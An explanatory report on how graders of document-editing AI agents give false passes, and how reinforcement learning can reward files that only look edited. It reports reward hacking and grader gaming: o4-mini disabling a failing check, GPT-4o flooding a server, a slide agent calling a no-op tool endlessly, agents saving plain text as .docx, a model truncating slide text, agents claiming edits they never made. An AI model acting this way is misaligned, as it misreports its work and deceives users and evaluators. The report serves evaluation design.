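# Grading AI agents that edit documents, and how plausible files pass for finished edits

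## What is being graded when an agent edits a document?

A document-editing agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that changes office files. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language and one or more files, such as a spreadsheet and a slide deck. The agent opens the files, runs code or office tools on them, looks at the result and often fixes its mistakes. When it stops, it returns files, which make up the artifact, and a message about what it did, which is the agent's report and may not match the artifact.

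Agents that edit documents are now ordinary office software. Constantin reported in November that Microsoft had put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside its Copilot assistant (*Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, 2026). Microsoft is retiring its separate agents for those programs by the end of December 2026 because the Copilot chat now creates and edits documents directly, according to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026).

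Even a small edit request can require changes in several places. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, describe task OBM-032 from their benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for office edits. A business analyst asks an agent to correct California's electricity total for January 2024 in a review workbook and to update the slides for a meeting. The workbook gives 20,705,477 megawatt-hours (MWh), but the authoritative records imply 20,075,477. The agent must put the approved figure into the workbook and the slide's chart, and update the conclusions that depend on it. It must also keep the chart editable for colleagues and leave the raw source records, the other states and the other months unchanged. An agent that corrects only the workbook has done too little, which Wu and Wu call under-editing. An agent that makes every correction but also rewrites the raw records has over-edited.

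The two figures have one pair of digits swapped and differ by about 3 percent. Someone glancing at the finished slide could easily fail to notice whether the bar for January had changed.

A person or a program then has to decide whether the agent made the edit. In a benchmark, these decisions produce the pass rates that developers and customers use to compare agents. In reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, the decision is the reward. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats human review as the gold standard but also as slow and expensive, so code and other language models do much of the grading. In this report, a grader is the whole procedure that turns a submission into a pass, a fail or a score, and it consists of separate checks. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for one piece of scoring logic among several.) In one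 of Anthropic's examples that is close to document work, Descript built the tests for its video-editing agent around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well.

### What an office file contains

A .docx, .xlsx or .pptx file is a ZIP archive of smaller files called parts. Most parts are in XML, a text format that labels each piece of content with tags. Anyone can see the parts by adding .zip to the file name and opening the archive, as Microsoft's *Open Packaging Conventions Fundamentals* explains. Each worksheet and slide has its own part, and further parts record how they all connect, according to Ecma International's *Office Open XML Overview* (2008), which comes from the committee that standardised the format.

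A file can be valid and contain almost nothing. Ecma International has published a complete Word document that has three parts and whose only content is the sentence "Hello, world." A grader that tested only whether a .docx file existed and opened would accept this document for any request for a Word document. Checks on a file's existence, type, size, keywords or appearance are surface checks, which do not establish that the agent made the requested edit.

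The format stores different aspects of a document in different places, and these can become inconsistent. Formulas are the simplest case. Microsoft's *Working with Formulas* shows the XML of a sheet in which cells A1 to A5 hold the numbers 1 to 5. Cell A6 holds the formula `SUM(A1:A5)` and the value 15 from the last calculation. If an agent's script rewrites the XML so that A5 holds 10, the formula should now give 20, but the stored value remains 15 until some program recalculates the sheet. If the agent instead deletes the formula and keeps the 15, the sheet looks the same and is still correct, but A6 will no longer update when somebody changes the cells above it.

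Graders also run into the split between a formula and its stored value. The Python library openpyxl, which reads and writes workbooks, returns one or the other. One user edited a cell with it, saved the file and got an empty result instead of a number. Charlie Clark replied on the library's mailing list that, to get the values of formulas after an edit, the file must go through an application such as Excel. A grader that skips this step may reject a good edit.

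The numbers a spreadsheet displays can also differ from the numbers its cells hold. If two cells each hold 10.005 and are formatted to show cents, both display $10.01. Their sum is $20.01 if the program adds the stored values and $20.02 if it adds the displayed ones. The standard, whose text docx4java hosts, includes a setting that controls which values the program uses.

Text can also be stored differently from how it appears. Word divides a paragraph into runs, stretches of text with identical formatting. In an example from Ecma International, the word "three" in the phrase "this is three runs" is formatted differently, so the phrase occupies at least three runs. A search of the raw XML for the whole phrase finds nothing, even though a reader can see it. Excel stores repeated text once, in a shared table, and each cell that uses it holds only a pointer to the entry. An agent that rewrites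 the entry to change one cell changes every cell that points to it.

Text in a Word document can look like a heading without having a heading style. Word has named styles such as "Heading 1", and it can build a table of contents from the headings that use them. But writers don't have to use these styles, and as the Library of Congress' *DOCX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500:2008-2016, ECMA-376, Editions 1-5* notes, a document's structure may exist only in its fonts and indentation. If a user asks for a new section heading and the agent types the words in large bold letters, the page looks right, but a table of contents built from heading styles will leave the new section out.

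Charts matter most for OBM-032. PowerPoint keeps a chart's data in a small Excel workbook inside the slide deck, as python-pptx's *Chart* page explains. The chart's own XML holds a second copy, which PowerPoint uses to draw the chart. A bug report for the free office suite LibreOffice included a deck whose chart showed 4.3 for a data point while the workbook held 10. According to a later comment in the same discussion, LibreOffice saved a user's changes to the chart's copy but not to the workbook, so when someone next edited the data in Microsoft Office, it refreshed the chart from the workbook and the changes were lost. An agent could cause the same problem by correcting California's January total only in the chart's copy. The slide would show the corrected figure in the meeting, but the wrong one would return the first time a colleague opened the chart to edit it.

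Whole sheets can also be hidden. The workbook part records a state for each sheet, and Microsoft's *Retrieve a list of the hidden worksheets in a spreadsheet document* distinguishes "hidden" sheets, which a user can hide from the menu, from "very hidden" ones, which require code to set. The accountancy body ICAEW's *Excel tips and tricks 460* advises reviewers to look for both kinds, since formulas may refer to them. If a visible price is the product of a visible cost and a rate on a hidden sheet, an agent that changes the rate alters the price without editing any visible cell. Unhiding the sheet also changes the workbook, even though every value stays the same.

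This separation supports later editing. Ecma International explains that the format should let later users edit a document at the level at which its creator worked, and that converting a vector drawing into a bitmap would fall short of this. By that standard, an agent that pasted a picture of the corrected chart over the old one would not have finished OBM-032, however good the slide looked. To catch this, a grader needs native-state checks, which read the document's own objects and properties, such as formulas, list settings, styles and chart data. Office files contain many other elements that a check might need to read. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems understand office files, includes questions about speaker notes, page headers and named ranges (cells that an author has named).

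### The evidence available to a grader

A grader can use four kinds of evidence: the agent's report, the record of its actions, the file it produced, and a comparison of that file with the starting file.

The agent's report is the easiest to read but the weakest evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its work with the words "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. For OBM-032, the equivalent would be a message that the workbook and slides now agree, which an agent can write without opening the slides.

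The transcript records the agent's messages, its commands and their output. It can reveal things that the finished files don't show. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, used transcripts to look for cheating in its past tests of agents. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Several language models read each transcript alongside a list of known tricks and information about the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and the system combines the ratings. In document work, a transcript with no command that touches the slide deck is strong evidence that the agent did not update the chart. A command that saves the deck is much weaker evidence that the agent did update it, because the command may have run without error and still written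 the old number.

The grader has to open the artifact to check what the user receives. It can then run target checks, each of which tests whether a requested change is in the right place with the right value. OBM-032 needs target checks for the workbook, the chart and the data behind it, and the conclusions. Wu and Wu point out that agreement among these places isn't enough, because they could all repeat the same wrong number.

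A grader cannot tell from the finished file alone what the agent damaged. If a total the agent wasn't asked to change is wrong in the finished workbook, it may have been wrong from the start. Preservation checks therefore compare everything outside the request with the file the agent received. The comparison cannot simply be byte for byte, because a program may rearrange the XML when it saves a file without changing anything a user would care about. Wu and Wu instead define what has to match for each task. Preservation checks are also not enough by themselves, because an agent that returns the original file unchanged passes all of them.

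### Wrong verdicts, and whose intent counts

A grader can accept a submission in which the agent did not properly make the edit (a false pass) or reject one in which it did (a false fail). Surface checks tend to produce false passes, but stricter checks can produce false fails. In another of Wu and Wu's tasks, the agent put January's total into a chart as 20.075477 million MWh, the exact approved figure. The checker rejected it because the reference answer was rounded to 20.0755 million and the tolerance was too narrow to allow a difference of 23 MWh.

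Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the grader's designer did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, but the same thing happens in tests of finished models. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. It separates solution contamination, in which a model gets information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the scoring system without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Copying the reference workbook from a neighbouring folder would be solution contamination. Most false passes in document editing look more like grader gaming.

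CAISI's own examples come from software and computer security. The evaluator wants a model to fix a bug, but the grader checks whether the code passes certain tests. When a bug made an internal check in a program fail, OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check and passed. On a security benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and it got the point because the grader checked only whether the server was down.

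Successful cheating was uncommon in these logs. Hamin and Edelman found it in 4.8 percent of runs on the security benchmark, and in 0.3 percent or less for each type of cheating on the two other benchmarks they list. They present these figures as lower bounds, and CAISI saw unsuccessful attempts much more often. The models are also old by now, and none of the tasks involved office documents, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a document grader goes wrong. The mechanism still carries over. The analyst in OBM-032 wants the figure corrected everywhere it matters, but a careless grader might only check whether "20,075,477" appears somewhere in the files.

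According to NIST's *Background* to the same work, a shortcut can count as cheating even if the model broke no explicit rule and did not understand that the shortcut was unwanted, because the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent. NIST regards a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important question, with consequences for real use. A score earned through a loophole is misleading regardless of what the model understood, and it puts models that kept to the intent of the task at a disadvantage.

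This seems the right standard for document edits, but it requires the evaluator to know the intent and write it down. Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. OBM-032 comes close, because it specifies the approved figure, the places that must change and the material that must not. A request to "tidy up the January numbers" would not, and there may be no right answer as to whether a pass was false. When the intent is clear, the agent's motives don't affect the grade. Passing an agent that corrects the workbook but honestly forgets the slides is the same mistake as passing one that types the new total into an empty cell because it expects a keyword search.

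## How can a grader pass an edit that was never made?

A grader gives a false pass when an agent satisfies its checks without making the required edit. Surface checks are especially vulnerable to this in editing tasks because the agent starts with a file that already exists, opens and contains most of the right words.

Three benchmarks use such checks. *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sets agents 300 tasks involving Word, Excel, email and other office programs, with checking functions chosen for each task. The models it tested are long out of date, but its way of checking remained in use. *OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) spreads the same 300 tasks over long conversations and adds 302 new ones written by language models. OSWorld, from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, gives the agent a whole Linux desktop and tests the state of the machine at the end.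 *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how these benchmarks check Word documents. It reports that OfficeBench and OdysseyBench rely on keywords and file existence, while OSWorld relies on matching text and reading particular properties.

### What each surface check establishes

An existence check tests whether a file with the expected name is in the expected folder. One OfficeBench task asks for a summary of an image in a PDF called notification.pdf, and Wang and colleagues list `file_exist(file="notification.pdf")` as its check. An empty file with that name should satisfy it. The check at least shows that the agent created something, but in an editing task the starting file satisfies it before the agent does anything. OfficeBench also checks that files are absent. For the request "Delete the result files from last month", it tests whether April.docx is gone, so an agent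 that emptied the whole folder would pass.

Checking a file's extension can catch an agent that returns a PDF when the user needs a workbook, but it doesn't show whether the contents match the extension. An agent could pass this check by saving one line of plain text as review.xlsx.

Testing whether the file opens rules out that trick, but it shows only that one particular program could read the file. Wu and Wu point out that a file can pass such a test and still not open, recalculate or display properly in Microsoft Office. The test also doesn't check whether the agent did what the user asked, so the unedited starting file passes, and so does Ecma International's "Hello, world." document.

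A grader can also check whether the file has changed by comparing modification dates or hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes, and in practice any change to the bytes produces a different one. If the hash is the same as before, the agent didn't edit that file. A different hash doesn't prove that the agent edited the contents, because a script that loads a workbook and saves it again will usually change the hash without changing any cells. Modification dates are even weaker evidence, since saving a file updates its date even when the contents are identical.

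Keyword checks are the first in this list to look at content. In one OfficeBench task, the user wants only their own car's records copied into car_records.xlsx. The grader checks that the file contains "Civic" and not "BMW". A workbook containing only the word "Civic" passes, and so does one that lists every car in the source except the BMWs.

OdysseyBench writes this looseness into its instructions for the model that creates the tasks. For Word documents, the instructions say it is enough to check a subset of the most important keywords. They also advise splitting keywords into chunks and skipping the punctuation, so that the check isn't too strict. But if a grader splits "Status: approved" into "Status" and "approved", a document that reads "Status: not approved" passes.

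Even when a document contains the exact phrase a grader looks for, the edit can be wrong. In Wu and Wu's task OBM-062, an agent had to change a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It wrote the new deadline but dropped the condition that the supplier must first provide a compliant invoice. Their checker caught the omission, but a search for the new deadline would not have.

Comparing all of the extracted text with a reference is stronger, because it also catches unwanted changes to the wording. OfficeBench compares the result with a finished reference document when the task is to add a paragraph reading "Approved!" to the end of Application.docx. But a text-only comparison misses any edit that doesn't change the text. One of WordEval's tasks is to make the word "Target" bold, and the unedited file would pass a text-only comparison because its text is identical to the reference's.

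Approximate text matching can also give a high score to a file the agent never edited. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes a large repair of the benchmark, reports that the function `compare_docx_files` now returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. This gives credit for files that are close to correct, but the starting file is often already close. If a request changes 20 words of a 2,000-word report, about 99 percent of the words match before the agent begins.

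The last kind of surface check compares an image of the page with an image of the reference. The comparison needs some tolerance because a missing font can shift a whole page. For PDFs, XLANG Lab uses perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short fingerprint that is similar for similar images. The tolerance can hide a small edit, and how often it does depends on the threshold. Comparing images also can't distinguish objects that look the same. Park and colleagues give the example of a numbered list in which an agent has typed "1." and "2." as ordinary characters. The list looks right, but Word won't renumber it when somebody adds an item.

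Some of the functions in these benchmarks are target checks, which read the specific cell the agent was supposed to change. In an OfficeBench task to change Carol's midterm score to 98, the grader reads the one cell where that score belongs. An example check in OdysseyBench's instructions tests for 200000 in row 5, column 2 of a salary workbook. However, an agent that wrote the expected value into every cell of the column would still pass.

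A check can also test the right property too loosely. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld's 361 tasks, describes one in which a user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and wants to zoom out a little. The sheet starts at 260 percent, and the grader tests only whether the zoom level went down. An agent that zoomed out to an unreadable 10 percent would get full marks.

### Seven submissions for one task

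The table below applies the surface checks to seven invented submissions for OBM-032, the California electricity task. The keyword check passes if the approved figure, 20,075,477, appears anywhere in either file. Every other check must hold for both the workbook and the deck.

The verdicts depend on a few assumptions. The approved figure appears nowhere in the starting files, and a formula produces the January total in the starting workbook. Every agent that rewrites the conclusions happens to use the reference's wording. The text comparison covers cells and text boxes but not charts. The image comparison is loose enough to ignore a different font. The keyword, text and image checks read the files through office software, so they fail on anything that doesn't open.

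| Submission | Exists | Extension | Opens | Changed | Keyword | Text matches | Looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged files | False pass | False pass | False pass | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | False pass |
| New files under the old names: text copied and corrected, chart pasted as a picture, formulas gone | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass |
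| Plain text saved as .xlsx and .pptx | False pass | False pass | Rejected | False pass | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Workbook and conclusions corrected, chart left alone | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass |
| Everything corrected, but a typed number replaces the formula | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass |
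| Everything corrected, but the agent also rewrote some raw records | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | False pass | Rejected | False pass |
| Correct edit | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The existence and extension checks accept all six bad submissions. The text comparison does best, wrongly passing three, and is the only check that detects the rewritten records. It would miss damage that doesn't change the text. For example, Wu and Wu found eight workbooks in which the AI agent Codex had made the requested edits but had also unhidden a sheet.

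A grader that required all seven checks to pass would still accept three bad submissions: the rebuilt files, the uncorrected chart and the typed number. Each has the right words on the page, but a chart or formula is wrong. A much more sensitive image comparison might catch the uncorrected chart, where one bar is about 3 percent too tall. It would miss the other two, because a pasted picture and a typed number can look exactly like the originals.

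The table also makes the text comparison look better than it is. If an agent made every correction but worded the conclusion in its own way, an exact match would reject the good edit, and loosening the match to accept it would bring back some of the false passes.

### Doing nothing, doing something easier, and failing unnoticed

Sometimes the agent returns the starting files unchanged or stops before it reaches the edit. Checking that the files exist and open won't catch this, because the starting files already did. A grader that adds up points may give the submission some credit for the content left intact. This is the easiest false pass to prevent, because comparing the submission with the starting file shows that they are the same.

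In other cases the agent did something easier than the task. Wu and Wu describe an example in task OBM-034, where a workbook had to show a correct average. The agent's operator reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. The current values were right, and the submission passed the checks on recalculated numbers and on the chart. It failed only because the checker also tested whether the formula was still editable and whether the result updated when the source data changed.

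Epoch AI estimates that agents can replace much of the intended clicking with scripts in about 30 percent of OSWorld's tasks, and that a further 15 percent need only a text terminal. OSWorld doesn't penalise these shortcuts, and they shouldn't matter for document edits either, as long as the resulting file is as good as one a careful person would have made. A shortcut becomes a problem when it leaves out something the user needs, such as a live formula.

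The agent may also have tried to make the edit and failed without anybody noticing. Suppose a script tries to replace a phrase that Word has split into several runs. If the script searches each run separately, it finds no match, changes nothing, saves the file and finishes without an error. The saved file exists, opens and has a new hash, and the agent may sincerely report success.

Agents often miss signs that something has gone wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) diagnosed 122 genuine failures on web and desktop tasks. Faulty planning and failures to verify the result or respond to feedback were more common than errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong control. Their categories include stopping too early and repeating an action that has no effect. The benchmarks caught all 122 failures, so none were false passes, but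 when an agent doesn't notice its own failure, only the grader is left to catch it.

The agent that left the chart unchanged in OBM-032 may have forgotten it, skipped it to save effort, or run a script that never reached it. The grader should give the same verdict in all three cases, but the remedy for the agent differs. An agent that didn't notice its failure can improve by reopening its file and looking. Looking again would do little for an agent that has learned a shortcut, since the file already contains what the agent meant to put there. The grader's designer then has to work out which property of the document the shortcut destroys and test for it.

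### What later revisions and audits found

OSWorld has had the most thorough repairs. XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking the benchmark before its release in 2024, but still received reports of about 300 problems over the next 15 months. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. The lab tried to change only the evaluators and leave the tasks alone.

Most of the document and spreadsheet repairs made the checks more tolerant. One task had asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs, and the old grader had not allowed for both ways of treating the blank line between them. Other graders had rejected formulas that worked the same way as the reference but were written differently. XLANG Lab also changed the spreadsheet comparison to ignore formatting that doesn't affect content, such as dollar signs, and to handle both calculated and manually entered data. If the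 last change lets a typed number pass where the reference has a formula, it removes some false fails but also passes the typed-number submission from the table. The right verdict depends on whether the user needed a live formula.

The complaints probably pushed the repairs in this direction because they came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Developers have a reason to investigate the grader when their agent fails unfairly, but they may never look when it passes unfairly. XLANG Lab says that most people who find a problem in a benchmark have little motivation to report it.

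The best audit also does not measure how often OSWorld accepts bad work, because it was designed to include only runs marked as failures. Dong and colleagues took 150 such runs from five benchmarks and had two language models and two groups of people judge whether the verdicts were right. Of the 57 OSWorld runs, 8 had completed the task and 2 had faced a broken task, so 17.5 percent of the failing verdicts were wrong.

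Epoch AI's review found serious errors in about 10 percent of tasks, which Epoch considers normal for an AI benchmark. That figure combines lax graders, such as the zoom check, with overly strict ones, wrong reference answers and instructions that nobody could follow. One strict grader, for a car rental search, required a pick-up time of noon that the user had never mentioned. The total doesn't show the false-pass rate separately, and neither XLANG Lab nor Dong and colleagues give one.

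XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026, according to its *OSWorld* page. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes 108 long tasks, each with many weighted checkpoints instead of a single pass-or-fail check. An agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. With more checkpoints, one lax check is less likely to decide the whole verdict, but the grader can still miss a skipped edit if no checkpoint covers it.

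According to WordEval's 2026 comparison, OfficeBench and OdysseyBench still verify Word documents the older way, by checking for keywords and whether a file exists. Evaluator functions also spread between projects. Scale AI documents over 100 of them, including `compare_docx_files`, which shares its name with an OSWorld function, and a table comparison that can apply rules about pivot tables and frozen panes. A function's name is a poor guide to how strict a grader is, because much of that strictness depends on the rules and thresholds a designer sets for each task.

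### When surface checks are good enough

Surface checks take almost no resources to run and return the same result on the same file every time. They also suit tasks that language models write in bulk. OdysseyBench's task writer had to choose its checks from a fixed list of functions, and Wang and colleagues discarded any task whose criteria fell outside the list. The alternative can take a lot of labour, as it did for OSWorld. XLANG Lab concluded that providing reliable rewards "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

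Some surface checks rarely reject good work, which is another argument for using them. A deck that is missing, won't open or has the same hash as before cannot contain a corrected chart, so a grader can reject it at once, as long as the instructions specify the file name. OdysseyBench's rules require exact names because an agent given a vague task may save good work under a name the grader never looks for.

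The argument is much weaker for keywords and text, because a correct edit may be worded differently. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the string, address and program checks of WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs. The checks in WorkArena, which read individual records and fields in business software, wrongly failed none of 24. The samples are small and neither benchmark tests document editing, but the result counts against the idea that matching text is the safe option and that reading structured data causes unfair failures.

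A keyword search can work well when the search term includes a label for the field being checked. To check that a meeting starts at 10:30 on 17 May 2024, OfficeBench searches the calendar file for `DTSTART:20240517T1030`. DTSTART marks the start of an event, so the same time in a note or a title won't satisfy the search, which makes it close to a target check. The bare figure "20,075,477" has no such label, so a search for it could match anywhere in the file.

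Surface checks therefore work best as a first filter. If one fails, grading can stop, and if they all pass, the file goes on to target and preservation checks. Surface checks are enough on their own only when they cover everything the request asked for, such as creating an empty file with a given name. They are also safer in a one-off test than in training. An agent that has never seen a keyword check will usually pass it by doing the work, but an agent that gets thousands of attempts and a reward for each pass has many chances to discover that the keyword alone is enough.

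## Does reinforcement learning teach agents to produce plausible files?

In principle, if the grader accepts files that look right and the agent sometimes makes them, reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to produce such files again. A short calculation shows why, and also shows what happens to an agent that admits it failed. However, there is only limited evidence that this has happened in document training.

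### How one group of attempts changes an agent

Many developers train agents with group-relative methods, of which the best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, the grader gives each attempt a reward, and the training program compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the attempt's advantage. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, use a standard form of the calculation:

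advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the agent more likely to act the same way again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger this effect.

Suppose the agent has to correct California's January total in the slide deck from OBM-032, and it tries eight times. In five attempts, its script saves the deck without changing the chart, so the deck opens and has a new hash but still shows the old figure. In two attempts, the agent corrects the chart. In the other attempt, it can't make the edit, so it leaves the deck unchanged and reports the failure. A surface grader that tests only whether the deck opens and has changed gives a score of 1 to every attempt except the honest report. A content grader that reads the chart's data gives a 1 only to the two attempts that corrected the chart.

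| Attempt | Number | Reward from surface grader | Advantage | Reward from content grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but unedited file | 5 | 1 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Real edit | 2 | 1 | +0.38 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Honest report of failure | 1 | 0 | −2.65 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the surface grader, the mean reward is 7/8, or 0.875, and the standard deviation is about 0.331. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.875) / 0.331 = +0.38, and the honest report gets (0 − 0.875) / 0.331 = −2.65. With the content grader, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, which gives the other two figures.

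The surface grader gives real edits and plausible files the same score, so training reinforces each of them equally. But there are more plausible files, so their advantages add up to +1.89, compared with +0.76 for the real edits. Training therefore most reinforces whichever kind of passing attempt the agent already produces most often.

Training discourages the honest report seven times as strongly as it pushes any other attempt in the group, and this effect grows as honest reports become rarer. If only one attempt in sixteen were an honest failure and the rest passed, the honest attempt's advantage would be −3.87. The training program usually applies the advantage to everything the agent wrote during the attempt. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes spreading each attempt's advantage over all the tokens (words and pieces of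 words) in the agent's output. So if a plausible file came with the message "I have updated the chart", training would make that sentence more likely too, and would make "I could not update the chart" less likely.

Switching to the content grader removes the reward for plausible files, but it doesn't reward honesty. The honest report and the five plausible files all get an advantage of −0.58, because none of them contains the edit. To favour honesty, the reward has to score an admitted failure higher than a concealed one. If the honest report earned 0.2 instead of zero, its advantage would rise to −0.18 and that of the plausible files would fall to −0.65. On hard tasks, however, this could teach the agent to give up early. If the other seven attempts in a group all earned zero, the same 0.2 would give the honest report an advantage of +2.65.

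The surface grader also gives the agent nothing to learn from once every attempt passes. All eight rewards are then equal and every advantage is zero, even if seven of the eight decks still show the wrong figure. Other parts of the reward can then determine what the agent learns. *MiMo-V2.6* includes a penalty for successful attempts that are long compared with others in their group. This is a sensible way to save computing when every passing attempt has made the edit, but skipping an edit usually takes fewer steps than making it. Suppose all eight attempts pass, six with plausible files and two with real edits, and the real edits each lose 0.1 of their reward for length. The plausible files would get an advantage of +0.58 and the real edits −1.73, whereas the content grader favored the real edits.

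This example has two limitations. Some developers, including Xiaomi's team, subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The surface grader would then give +0.125 and −0.875, which have the same signs as in the example but different sizes. More importantly, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the agent tries. An agent that makes the edit correctly in all eight attempts learns no bad habit from a surface grader. The danger is greatest on tasks where a correct edit is hard to make but a plausible file is easy to produce.

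### Why small rewards can have large effects

Reward designers often give a little credit for partial progress, since an agent that never succeeds would otherwise have nothing to learn from. *SheetAlign* (2026), which trains agents to edit spreadsheets by writing programs, does this in its first stage of training. Of the reward, 0.82 depends on whether the workbook is correct, 0.10 on whether the program runs and 0.06 on the quality of the program's output. A program that runs but produces the wrong workbook therefore earns a small positive reward, while one that crashes gets between −0.06 and −0.12.

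Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify these small amounts. If a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them does not affect the normalized values. Seven attempts at 0.10 and one at −0.10 produce the same +0.38 and −2.65 as seven ones and a zero. The credit for running is harmless when some attempts in the group are correct, because those earn far more. When none are correct, running is the only thing rewarded. That may be right for a model that can barely write a working program, but an agent whose programs always run would learn nothing from it.

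Giving the same credit for a file's existence is much worse. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system in which language models write both the tasks for computer-using agents and the code that scores them. In early versions, one scoring program gave 0.3 points if `report.xlsx` existed, without checking its contents. If no attempt in a group of eight made the edit but seven left a file under that name, the one without a file would again get −2.65. The finished system scans for this pattern and makes the model rewrite the scoring code. *CUA-Gym* presents this grader flaw as an example of what a reward writer might do, so it isn't evidence that a trained agent exploited it.

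A slide-making agent learned to collect a tiny reward for doing nothing. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to research a topic and build a slide deck in up to 35 turns. Each successful action earned a reward of 0.01 plus any change in the deck's quality score. The `review_deck` tool always reported success, whatever state the deck was in, while tools that created slides could fail and reduce the agent's reward.

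The training worked for the first 200 steps. The model finished 95.8 percent of 48 test briefs, up from 70.8 percent before training, and its average quality score rose from 0.544 to 0.724. By step 300 it finished none. It took two useful actions and then called `review_deck` for the other 33 turns. By step 1,000 it called the tool on every turn, made no slides and earned a total reward of 0.35.

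Meanwhile, the average training reward kept improving, from about −0.59 just after step 200 to about −0.11 after step 400. Anyone who watched only that curve would have thought the agent was getting better. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took the varied rewards at step 300 as a sign of healthy diversity, but learned they were wrong when they tested the model.

They blame the 0.01 bonus, the lack of any term holding the model close to its starting behaviour, and their groups of only two attempts. With two attempts, the formula always gives +1 to the better one and −1 to the other unless the rewards are equal, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1. They suggest penalising calls to tools that change nothing, or reducing the reward for each repeated call. This agent ended up with no slides, so even checking that the final deck existed would have caught it. An agent that earned the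 same easy reward by saving a file would be harder to notice.

### Text files with Word names

Only one of the training cases here involves agents handing in fake Office files. Tan and colleagues built DEAL, a testbed in which small models work through a stream of tasks and learn from feedback on each. In the office half, the agent works with company files, 44 percent of them spreadsheets, and hands in workbooks, Word documents and reports. A larger language model plays the user and scores the work against a rubric that the agent cannot see.

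Some agents could not build a valid Word document. An agent could instead write Markdown, plain text with simple formatting marks, and save it with a .docx name. The text might be plausible, and a simulated user that judged only the text could still give partial credit. Tan and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that agents increasingly exploit during training.

They added a check, or gate, before the rubric. If a required file is missing or malformed, the whole reward is zero, however good the text. They then compared training with and without the gate, using Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Without the gate, the reward collapsed after step 40 and the model's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, rose sharply. With the gate, entropy stayed stable and the reward kept improving.

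This is good evidence that the gate helped that run, but weaker evidence that training taught the model to fake documents. The ungated reward fell. If the model had simply learned that fake files earn credit, that reward should have held steady or risen while the quality of the files fell. The malformed files may have made the training signal so erratic that the model stopped learning, but we can't tell from the reward and entropy curves whether that is the explanation. Tan and colleagues don't report the number of fake files at each step, which would have shown whether they became more common.

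Training runs of this kind also collapse for unrelated reasons. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work in a command-line terminal and often saw runs collapse after 300 steps. Reducing noise from their computing infrastructure could be enough to get a smooth run of 1,000 steps instead. One comparison on one small model therefore leaves a good deal of room for chance. That comparison also used REINFORCE++ with a single attempt at each task, so the group calculation above doesn't describe each training step.

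The gate is also narrow, because it stops text disguised as a Word document but lets a valid document without the requested change through to the rubric. A more direct experiment would train two copies of one agent on the same edits, one with a surface grader and one with a grader that reads the content, and track how many unedited files each copy produced during training.

### Slides that fit because the text is cut off

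The clearest examples of training producing output that only looks right come from slides, though these are made from scratch in HTML, the language of web pages. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a reward for slide training with three levels. The first checked what the HTML declared, such as colours, fonts and spacing. The second measured the slide as drawn by a browser-like program, including the width and height of each element. The third checked the finished picture for defects such as odd patches of empty space.

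During training, the model found ways to satisfy the measurements without making a good slide. When a slide had too much text, the model sometimes cut off the excess abruptly and sometimes manipulated the spacing. Cutting off the text removes the overflow that a layout rule would penalise, but the reader loses the end of the sentence. A surface check on an edited deck could reward the same behaviour. For example, an agent asked to make a paragraph fit on its slide could pass the check by hiding the last two lines.

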